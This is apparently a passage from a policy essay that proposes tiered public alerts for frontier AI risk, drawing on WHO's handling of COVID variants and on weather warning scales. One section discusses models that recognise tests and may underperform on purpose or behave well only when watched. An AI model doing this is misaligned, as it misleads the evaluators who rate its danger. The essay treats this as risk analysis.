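| 4 | Withholds the model | Coordinates an emergency response | Prepares to disconnect exposed systems |

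If two rows were the same for everyone, the designers could merge them. Not every reader needs a new task at every step.

A scale can also have too few tiers in the range where most models fall, which makes a rise easy to miss, as with Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment. One solution would be to add more grades of "low", but it is simpler to print the previous rating next to the new one.

### Total risk or added risk

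Absolute risk, unlike marginal risk, includes the danger that already exists. Suppose 45% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with the help of a new model. The apparent marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed with it | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, without AI | 10% | 35 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 15% | 30 points |
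| The company's previous model | 38% | 7 points |
| The strongest rival model | 42% | 3 points |

There is a good argument for the last row, since blocking the new model would leave nearly all of the danger in place. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had indicated that they might take competitors' models into account. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It had to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't meaningfully increase.

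Judging each release against the one before can let the total risk rise through small additions, even though every release looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this approach a "slippery slope" for open-weight models.

A company's safeguards may still be useful even if a competitor is careless. According to Williams and colleagues, misuse risk would stay the same after a second company relaxed its safeguards only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Accidents such as bad medical advice also increase with the number of users. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be almost 2%.

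Marginal risk can be most misleading when the total risk is highest. In a discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. Another objects with a case in which three developers each independently pose an 80% risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.2% (1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>). With only two of the developers it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points.

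Meta's 2025 framework had a similar gap. As quoted by Williams and colleagues, it classed a model as critical only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally capable models could each make an attack possible, neither would meet that test.

Fixing the baseline at a particular year stops the drift, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* warns that it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline would also eventually put almost every new model in the top tier, so the rating would no longer help anyone choose between them.

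Several proposals aim to keep the benefits of marginal ratings without the drift. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), ask developers to say whether their baseline includes existing AI models, to share more about what drives the risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The first request takes almost no effort, and developers have no good reason to refuse it. Anthropic's August report goes further by covering both absolute and marginal risk, an approach Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

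Companies could also raise standards by committing to match their competitors' safeguards. The Forum suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to do the same. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This promise is useful but does little if all the competitors are careless.

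A firmer answer is a risk budget, which caps total risk. *CENTRY* sets limits for the components of a single AI system, and a regulator could apply the same idea to the whole market. Once existing models had used up the budget, a new one could be released only if somebody reduced the risk elsewhere. This approach needs estimates of expected harm that are accurate enough to add together, and in most areas nobody has them yet.

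Until then, an alert system could use absolute risk to set the tier and marginal risk to choose the response. If five companies already sell models that can find serious flaws in banking software, a sixth such model belongs in the same tier as the others. The government might decide that blocking it would achieve little and focus on repairing the software instead. The tier would still tell banks that their software needed repairs.

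## Triggering an alert before the evidence is complete

Whoever runs an alert scheme has to decide how much evidence is enough to place a model in a tier. WHO has placed five coronavirus variants in its top category, variant of concern (VOC). It took about seven months to do so for two of them and 17 days for another.

### Five variants of concern

| Variant | Earliest known sample | First listing | VOC designation | Sample to VOC | Listing to VOC |
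|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | September 2020 | 18 December 2020, as VOC | 18 December 2020 | About 3 months | None |
| Beta | May 2020 | 18 December 2020, as VOC | 18 December 2020 | About 7 months | None |
| Gamma | November 2020 | 11 January 2021, as VOC | 11 January 2021 | About 2 months | None |
| Delta | October 2020 | 4 April 2021, as VOI | 11 May 2021 | About 7 months | 37 days |
| Omicron | 9 November 2021 | 24 November 2021, as VUM | 26 November 2021 | 17 days | 2 days |

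The dates come from WHO's *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants*, WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) and Subissi and colleagues. The lags in months are approximate because WHO dates most of the earliest samples only to the month. These lags also start from samples whose importance nobody understood at the time.

More than five of Delta's seven months passed before WHO listed it at all. Its genome probably contributed to the delay. Subissi and colleagues name four mutations that ranked near the top of the experts' watch list, and Delta had only one of them, while Theta, which barely spread, had all four. Delta's main advantage was that it passed more easily from person to person, and its ability to escape immunity was only modest. That sort of advantage shows up in case numbers, after the variant has been spreading for a while.

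Omicron was much easier to spot. It had many mutations, some already known to be worrying. One widely used PCR test also failed to detect one of its three target genes in Omicron samples, so laboratories could pick out likely cases without waiting for a full sequence. When WHO's experts met on 26 November, two days after South Africa reported the variant, they knew that cases were rising in almost every South African province and that the variant was becoming dominant faster than earlier variants had. They also had preliminary evidence that it caused reinfections more often.

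WHO made no claim about severity that day. Its 2021 definition of a variant of concern didn't require one, because a harmful change in how the epidemic was developing was enough. WHO had also reserved the right to designate, "when necessary", a variant that didn't meet all the criteria.

Omicron turned out to be less virulent than Delta. Subissi and colleagues call this "most likely a chance event" and warn that the next variant could be more severe. WHO's decision therefore shouldn't count as a false alarm. Nobody could have known in November 2021 that Omicron was less severe, and it did spread as fast as the early data suggested, displacing Delta by escaping immunity.

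Under its current rules, WHO would probably have kept Omicron as a variant of interest until hospital data came in. A variant of concern now requires at least moderate confidence in a serious harm, and on 26 November the experts had little basis for that. The stricter rule should produce fewer false alarms at the top level, but it makes the lower levels more important, because any early action has to start there.

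### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

AI developers also get their weakest evidence first. A benchmark takes hours or days, while a trial with volunteers in a laboratory takes months. The quick tests were good enough while models failed them, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build one.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models had approached some of its capability thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had crossed them. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

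Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and admits that its uncertainty made the case for action weak. This is a bigger problem for a public alert than for a company's internal policy. A company can add a filter because its staff are worried, but an alert has to convince a bank or a health ministry that has never seen the tests.

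The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers move from quick tests to slower ones. They can first compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If that is inconclusive, they test whether the new model removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model and compare the results.

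The first step, a quick comparison with earlier models, takes little effort, but it mostly clears models that are behind the frontier. It can't clear a model that beats all its predecessors, because it works by showing that the new model is weaker than one of them. The comparison is therefore least useful for the models that most need a rating in their first week.

Harder benchmarks would help for a time. The leading models already match or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks that need both biology and software skills. Replacing a test like this is expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task, to learn how hard it is for humans, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million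 dollars.

### What a laboratory trial found

Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory and found the results ambiguous, but its post didn't name the trial. The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows why such evidence is hard to use.

The team randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received no instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant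 ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, but even that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

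The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small for its finding of "no significant difference" to be read as "no danger". They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The result also depends on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Both findings can be right, since someone who needs to know how healthy cells look may learn more from a video than from a chatbot. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on laboratory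 uplift mixed. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

Robots may also take over some of the manual lab work. In *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote a protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A trial of beginners with poor manual skills is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with access to such a robot could do.

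### Why slow studies fall behind

Two new models came out while the volunteers were still at work, and the researchers had to add them partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and by then companies had released stronger models.

The gap is easiest to see with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly for software tasks. Over a nine-month study, horizons would therefore grow by

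2<sup>9/3.6</sup> = 2<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 5.7 times

If the best model could handle five-hour tasks when the study began, the best one at the end could handle tasks of about 28 hours.

The pace of growth is better established than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in either direction would put the nine-month growth between about 4.8 and 6.9 times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong. None of this shows that help with biology is growing at the same speed, because writing software doesn't require the manual skill that laboratory work does.

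A slow study is still worth running because a positive result remains useful after newer models are released. If a trial finds that last year's model gave novices substantial help, this year's stronger model very probably does too, so an alert system should let that result raise the new model's rating. It shouldn't let a finding of no help lower the rating, because the stronger model may help where the older one didn't.

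### Models that recognise a test

Even a fast, well-designed test can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They asked the models to sort 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from evaluations and some from ordinary users. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5.

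The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, but Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger models, so today's leading models may well do better.

Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. In a test of behaviour, it may act well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation is fake and nobody will get hurt. Its behaviour may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models' remarks about being tested on their skills from remarks about being tested on safety, and links the first kind to complying with requests. Testers who count both kinds together could miss a change in the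 kind that matters.

There is some contrary evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and had to ask the models directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, likewise argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

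A model that recognises a test hasn't necessarily cheated on it, but testers often can't tell whether it has. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Such a refusal should itself be able to trigger a provisional alert. Otherwise a developer whose model can't be assessed gets the same public rating as one whose model gives no cause for concern.

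### How likely does the danger have to be?

Since certainty isn't available, officials need a rule for acting on a probability. A simple one compares the cost of the two possible mistakes.

Let p be the probability that a model belongs in the higher tier. C is the cost of a false alarm, such as delayed products and wasted work by security teams. L is the loss that a correct alert prevents, minus the cost of the response.

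Expected cost of raising the alert: (1 − p) × C

Expected cost of staying quiet: p × L

Raising the alert is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a missed alarm does 20 times as much harm as a false one, so C = 1 and L = 20. Officials should then raise the alert once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, even though the model is still very probably safe. If a missed alarm did only five times as much harm, the threshold would be 16.7%, and if it did 100 times as much, 1%.

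Now suppose that experts think a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. That is below the line, so they test it. The test catches 90% of dangerous models, but also gives a positive result for 20% of safe ones. The model tests positive. Later, a second, independent test with the same accuracy comes back negative. It helps to imagine 10,000 such models:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that the model is dangerous |
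|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| After a positive first test | 180 | 1,960 | 8.4% |
| After a negative second test | 18 | 1,568 | 1.1% |

Officials should raise the alert when the first result puts the model above 4.8%, then lower it when the second puts the model well below that. Both decisions would be right given the evidence available at the time. Under a scheme that made the reversal embarrassing, officials would learn to wait for the second test before raising an alert.

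The second result is this reassuring only if the second test is as good as the first and has different weaknesses. If the model can recognise the second test, and the test therefore catches only half of the dangerous models, the negative result lowers the probability only to 5.4%. That is still above the line, so the alert should stay. Test awareness can change the decision even if it doesn't affect many models.

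### What the rule leaves out

About eleven of every twelve alerts raised after that first positive test would be false. The alert threshold already accounts for these false alarms, but the public may not tolerate them. If half the banks stopped responding after several false alarms, a correct alert would avert only half as much harm. L would then fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise to 9.1%, so the same test result would no longer justify an alert. Officials can partly guard against this by calling the rating provisional and publishing the probability with it.

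The result also depends too heavily on the starting estimate. If the experts had begun at 1% instead of 2%, the positive test would have raised their estimate to only 4.3%, just below the alert threshold. Few people could justify choosing one of those starting estimates over the other for a newly released model. The experts should probably write their estimate down before they see the test results, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to get the answer they want.

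The rule also allows only a single choice between acting and staying quiet, but officials can often wait a week for a better test. Waiting is reasonable if the model is closed and the developer agrees to hold the release, but much less so once anyone can download the model, because copies spread during that week.

C and L are also difficult to measure. The developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm, while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed one. A developer that counted only its own costs would therefore set the threshold too high. But if L includes a large enough imagined catastrophe, C/(C + L) falls almost to zero and every new model triggers an alert. L should therefore include only the harm that the alert would prevent, which is usually much less than all the harm the model might do.

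Each alert tier needs its own calculation of how probable harm must be to trigger it. Asking a company to share its test results is a small burden, so a small probability is enough. Withholding a model is far more disruptive and should require a higher probability, unless it would also prevent much more harm.

### Warning lines set ahead of the danger

An early-warning threshold should be set low enough to leave time to build safeguards before models become dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can manage 40-hour tasks, and that new safeguards take six months to build. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can manage grows about 3.2 times in six months, so the threshold should be about 13 hours. If the safeguards took only three months, it could be about 22 hours.

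The alert threshold should be set lower to allow for measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that measurements could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is equivalent to more than four months of progress at this pace. A developer that ignored this error could use up most of its six months before the alert.

Google used this kind of threshold in March 2025. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but disliked that Google alone had set the threshold and judged whether the model had passed it. They want thresholds to include safety margins and to be set with people outside the company.

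The warning prompted useful work inside Google, but a bank would also have needed those months to prepare. In a public scheme, the warning line should come with an action for outsiders, such as checking which of their systems are hardest to repair quickly.

These warning thresholds work best when progress is smooth. Virus variants arrived in jumps, and a model could likewise go from below the warning threshold to above the critical level in a single release. A warning threshold also becomes useless once every new model passes it, as has happened with the quick biology tests. Developers then need to replace it with one that is harder to reach.

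### Ratings that expire

Officials hesitate to raise an alert they might be unable to withdraw, and a provisional rating solves this problem. OpenAI's preliminary notice about Astra shows that a developer can issue a provisional rating and confirm it quickly.

The alert system needs a rule for when a rating reaches its expiry date and nobody has produced better evidence. Letting the rating lapse would allow a developer that wants a lower tier to delay the tests, while making it permanent would give officials little reason to finish them. The best default is probably to renew the rating for a short period and publish the reason, including what evidence is missing and who failed to supply it. A developer that has withheld access should face a higher tier at the second renewal.

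The period also has to suit the evidence. Thirty days is enough for a team of biologists to question a model, but not for a trial like Hong's. If a rating expires after a month but depends on a nine-month trial, it will be renewed repeatedly and readers will stop noticing. Each provisional rating should name a test that someone can finish before the rating expires. The longer trial can continue in the meantime and help assess the next generation of models.

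### High until proven safe

The most cautious approach is to give every new frontier model a high rating until somebody shows that it deserves a lower one. This gives the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, a reason to produce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken a similar approach in unclear cases.

The zone of ambiguity makes a high default hard to apply to every model. If no quick test can clear a model, every leading model stays in the high tier, and the health ministry learns nothing from the rating. Under the trigger rule, a high default makes sense only when the starting probability is already above the threshold. Here the starting probability is 2% and the threshold is 4.8%, so a high default isn't justified.

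Open-weight models that have not yet been released are a likely exception. An alert at that point can still keep the weights off the internet, so it averts more harm than any later alert. If L were 60 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 1.6%, and a starting estimate of 2% would be enough to ask for a delay. Once the test results came back, the developer could then decide whether to release the model. The high default would last only a few weeks, which is much easier to defend than an indefinite one.

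### Incidents and outside tests

A confirmed incident is the hardest trigger to dispute. If criminals have used a model to shut down a hospital, no benchmark is needed to show that it can help them. But the evidence comes after the harm. Waiting for an incident is tolerable for cyberattacks, which will probably start small, but a bad plan for pandemics, where the first incident could be the catastrophe. Near misses should also count as triggers, such as when a developer catches a user making serious progress on a weapon.

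Outside tests can come earlier, and the testers have less to gain from a low rating, but they depend on the developer for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a developer can still control. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, which at least warns readers. A government basing an alert on the assessment would still have to take METR's word for much of it, so the officials who set the tier should be able to see the full version.

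Anyone can test an open-weight model, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose ten groups test a safe model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly finding it dangerous. If their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) that at least one group will report a danger. An alert therefore shouldn't depend on whichever group found something alarming. Before testing starts, officials could choose a few groups whose results will count. If another group reports a surprising result, officials could ask one of the chosen groups to repeat the test.

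### An open-weight release, day by day

The remedies work better together than separately. In an invented example, Model E is a new open-weight model that is unusually good at biology. Experts put the chance that it belongs in tier 3 for biology, instead of tier 2, at 2%. Once the model is released, a missed alarm would do 20 times as much harm as a false one, so the threshold for an alert is 4.8%.

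The government hears about the release a week beforehand and asks for a delay, because the threshold before release is only 1.6%. The developer, which is in another country, refuses and points to its safety training, as developers of open models often do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Such figures are useful to a business that wants a well-behaved model, but they shouldn't lower an alert tier, because users can remove the refusals.

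| Day | What happens | Chance that it belongs in tier 3 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes the weights | 2% | Tier 2, provisional |
| 3 | Government testers remove the safeguards and get a positive result on a quick test | 8.4% | Tier 3, provisional until day 33 |
| 12 | A student publishes a cheap way to remove the safeguards | 8.4% | No change |
| 30 | A team of biologists gets little useful help, but the model seems to recognise the exercise | 5.4% | Tier 3, renewed until day 63 |
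| 55 | A second team disguises its tasks as ordinary work and also gets little help | 1.4% | Tier 2 |
| 70 | A company releases a version with extra training in biology, which tests positive | 8.4% for the new version | Tier 3 for the new version only, provisional until day 100 |
| 90 | Officials review both ratings | 1.4% and 8.4% | No change |

The alert on day 3 can't lead to a recall of the model, so it triggers precautions by other organizations. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more strictly. Cloud providers offer the model only to customers they can identify. The health ministry makes sure its laboratories would notice an unusual outbreak. These precautions are worth taking for a model with an 8.4% chance of being dangerous, and they are easy to relax later.

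The student's discovery on day 12 would get more press coverage than anything else in the three months, but it does not change the rating, because the government's testers had already removed the safeguards. If the original rating had relied on the model's refusals, it would no longer have been valid that afternoon.

The decision on day 30 is the hardest. Officials renew the rating and ask for a test that looks more like real use, because the model seemed to recognise the biologists' exercise and the team estimates that the exercise would have caught only half of dangerous models. If officials took the biologists' result at face value, the probability would be 1.1% and they would lower the alert. The second team's test would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. Its negative result lowers the probability to 1.4%, provided that the two teams didn't share a blind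 spot.

By day 55, companies and governments have spent 52 days on precautions against a model that was probably never in tier 3. This is a normal consequence of acting early, and officials should announce the change as openly as they announced the alert. The adapted version on day 70 then needs its own rating. Its extra training makes the earlier tests less reassuring, so the experts start again from 2% instead of 1.4%.

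A laboratory trial of Model E that began on day 20 is still running on day 90. If it takes nine months, it will finish around day 290. A positive result would be a reason to raise the rating of Model E and of any stronger model released in the meantime. A negative result would at most clear Model E as people were using it during the trial.

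## Naming the tiers and the models

Once the adapted version of Model E has its own rating, a cloud provider has to be able to tell it apart from the original. Virologists had the same problem with coronavirus variants in 2020 and 2021. WHO named the variants with Greek letters, which worked well for about six months, but then hundreds of different viruses shared one name.

### Several names for one virus

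Three scientific groups each had their own method for naming variants of SARS-CoV-2. The Economist's *Why coronavirus variants are named using the Greek alphabet* lists 501Y.V2, B.1.351 and 20H/501Y.V2 among the earlier names for Beta. Such names are useful to specialists but hard to remember, and a single wrong digit can point to a different variant.

Many people named variants after places instead, as in "UK variant" and "Indian variant". These names were easier to remember but could be wrong, because a variant may start in a country that does little sequencing and be detected first in one that does a lot. They also gave governments a reason not to look for variants or report them, since a country that did might have one named after it. When WHO introduced the new names, Maria Van Kerkhove, its technical lead for COVID-19, said that "no country should be stigmatized for detecting and reporting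 variants" (Axios, 2021).

It is less clear that place names make people prejudiced. *SARS-CoV-2 nomenclature* attributes a wave of prejudice against Indians to the name "Indian variant", but Masters-Waage, Jha and Reb (2020), in *COVID-19, Coronavirus, Wuhan Virus, or China Virus?*, found no such effect from names for the virus itself. In April 2020 they gave 504 people in the United States, Canada and India an article that used one of three names, including "Wuhan Virus", and then asked about their attitudes to Chinese people. The name made no detectable difference, and the data were about 21 times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. A second study of 412 people that August added "China Virus" and again found no detectable effect. However, the participants had probably heard the place names many times already, so one more article may not have mattered.

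In contrast, a US experiment, *Why public health framing matters* (2021), found that messages framing the virus by its country of origin may provoke prejudice. Both results could be right, because a whole message can have a larger effect than a name. The better reasons to avoid place names are that they can be inaccurate and that they penalize the countries that do the most surveillance.

### Greek letters, with two missing

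On 31 May 2021, WHO announced that it would use Greek letters to name coronavirus variants of interest and variants of concern. It kept the scientific names for research (WHO, 2021). Its advisers had considered Greek gods, fruits and plain numbering such as "VOC1". They also tried having an algorithm invent words, but it produced too few that were easy to say and weren't already the name of a person, place or company.

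WHO's Greek-letter names came too late to displace the place names people already used for the first variants. *A new infodemiological approach through Google Trends* (Rovetta and Castaldo, 2022) found that by September 2021, Italians' Google searches for Alpha, Beta and Gamma were still at least 79% below those for the English, South African and Brazilian variants. But "Delta variant" got nearly five times as many searches as "Indian variant". WHO named Delta 20 days after making it a variant of concern, but took more than five months to name Alpha. More of Delta's spread also came after it was named, so many Italians probably first looked it up under its new name. Under either explanation, an AI model should have its official name by the day of release.

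By November 2021 WHO had used twelve Greek letters to name coronavirus variants, and Nu was next. It skipped Nu and Xi and chose Omicron. WTVR's *FACT FOCUS* reports that WHO told the Associated Press people would confuse "Nu" with "new" and that Xi is a common surname. WHO cited its 2015 guidance on naming diseases, which advises against offending any cultural, national or ethnic group. But WHO hadn't explained this at first, according to PolitiFact, and social media users were already asking whether it wanted to avoid offending China's president, Xi Jinping.

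WHO could have removed both letters from its list in May, before any variant was due to receive them. Whoever names AI models or alerts should check the whole list of names in advance and publish the reasons for leaving any out.

### Everything is Omicron

Goodman's *Why no Pi?* reports that by early 2023 scientists had logged more than 650 descendants of Omicron, and WHO had given none of them a Greek letter. A WHO spokesman said that to get a new label, a variant would need to be different enough to change the public health response. Some scientists agreed, including the biologist Michael Worobey, who was happy to save Pi for another sudden jump like Omicron.

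Others thought the shared name misled people. Bette Korber, a variant specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had heard "very good doctors" say in public lectures that the virus had stopped evolving. It had actually changed so much that the antibody drugs for severe COVID-19 no longer worked against the latest subvariants.

A group of scientists and amateurs began inventing nicknames for coronavirus variants. One of them, the biologist Ryan Gregory, compares saying "Omicron" to answering "mammal" when somebody asks what is rustling in the bushes. The Latin name *Mus musculus* wouldn't help most people either, because they need the word "mouse". He told Geddes (2023), in *From Kraken to Pirola*, that a variant deserved a nickname if people would need to talk about it outside technical discussions, whether or not it was likely to cause a big wave.

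The nickname Kraken, for XBB.1.5, caught on. Critics said that naming a variant after a sea monster would frighten people, and WHO's 2015 guidance does warn against words that cause undue fear. The group switched to the names of stars, planets and other objects in space. Time explains that letters in the new names encoded the variant's ancestry. Arcturus begins with A because the variant descends from the BA.2 branch, and contains an R because it is a recombinant, a mixture of two earlier variants. Van Kerkhove asked people not to use the nicknames, but newspapers and some research papers used them anyway.

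In March 2023 WHO began rating Omicron's descendants separately. *Omicron Soup* (Geddes, 2023) reports that WHO also restricted Greek letters to variants of concern. No later variant has reached that category, so even a variant of interest like JN.1 has only its technical name.

WHO had used Greek letters both to identify COVID-19 variants and to signal concern about them, so it couldn't name a variant without raising the alarm. People need to know what to call something and how worried to be about it, and they need some protection against blaming the wrong party. No single label in the pandemic met all three needs.

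| Label | Identifies the variant | Conveys the level of concern | Avoids blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.1.1.7 | Yes, but hard to remember | No | Yes |
| UK variant | Only until the UK finds another | No | No |
| Alpha | Yes | Partly, since only worrying variants got a letter | Yes |
| Omicron, by 2023 | No | Misleadingly, since it covered variants of very different importance | Yes |
| Kraken | Yes | Sounds more alarming than intended | Yes |
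| Variant of concern | No | Yes | Yes |

An AI alert system should give every model a permanent, neutral name and publish the tier separately, so the name stays the same when the tier changes.

### How people read warning scales

The tiers need labels too, and research on weather warnings suggests that people can badly misread labels that look obvious. The US Storm Prediction Center forecasts severe storms on a five-level scale, from lowest to highest: Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. *Colorful Language*, by Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that asked 3,006 American adults to put these words in order of risk. Only 6.8% gave the official order, compared with the 0.8% expected from random guessing. The most common answer, given by 16.8%, put Slight below Marginal and Moderate below Enhanced.

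The scale originally had three levels: Slight, Moderate and High. In 2014 the centre wanted more detail at the lower end, but emergency managers relied on Moderate and High as thresholds for their own operations, so it kept those two levels unchanged. It named one of the new levels "Enhanced Slight", then shortened this to "Enhanced", which sounds worse than Moderate but ranks below it. AI developers that add a tier to an existing set of words could easily make the same mistake.

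People did a little better with colours, with 11.7% giving the official order. Nearly everyone put green at the bottom and most put red at the top, but the official top colour is magenta. The forecast map might have helped, but participants saw the words and colours without it. Even so, red should be the top colour on an AI scale.

*Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation* (Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues) tested alternatives on 3,000 American adults in 2020. Each person imagined receiving one tornado forecast on a Saturday morning and rated their concern from 0 to 100. The table gives the median ratings for the middle three levels.

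| What people saw | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only (Slight, Enhanced, Moderate) | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Number only ("Level 2 of 5" and so on) | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Word and number | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Probability only (5%, 15%, 30%) | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and probability | 20 | 50 | 45 |

Numbers worked on their own but not when added to the words, because people seemed to go by the word and ignore the number. This is a reason not to compromise by keeping a familiar label and putting a number in brackets after it. Probabilities also produced responses in the right order, but they worried people much less than the numbered levels did. If officials publish the probability behind a provisional AI alert, they should put the level and the recommended action first, because a figure like 8.4% may otherwise reassure people.

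Numbers also have a weakness, because people assume the steps between them are equal. Europe's avalanche scale has five levels, and the danger is supposed to rise exponentially from one to the next. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 320 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts how likely a person crossing a steep slope would be to set off an avalanche at each level. The average answers were about 9, 24, 46, 66 and 84 out of 100, close to a straight line. Only about one in ten users gave answers that rose by a bigger step each time. Professional forecasters didn't read the scale as intended either.

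If level 4 of an AI alert means ten times the expected harm of level 3, the labels should show that the steps are unequal. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports online experiments with 2,699 people, in which labels with unequal steps helped people understand charts of likelihood and impact when the underlying scale was also uneven. An AI alert could state the multiple, as in "level 4 of 4, about ten times the risk of level 3". If nobody can estimate the multiple, the alert should at least warn that the steps are unequal.

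### When is a model new?

Virus variants had precise names that were hard to remember, but AI models tend to have the opposite problem. A company chooses a memorable product name and may keep it while the product changes. If the developer replaces the parameters behind that name in June, a test from March describes a model that customers can no longer use. The name then covers several different things, as "Omicron" did. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are one model under two names, which is the problem Beta had.

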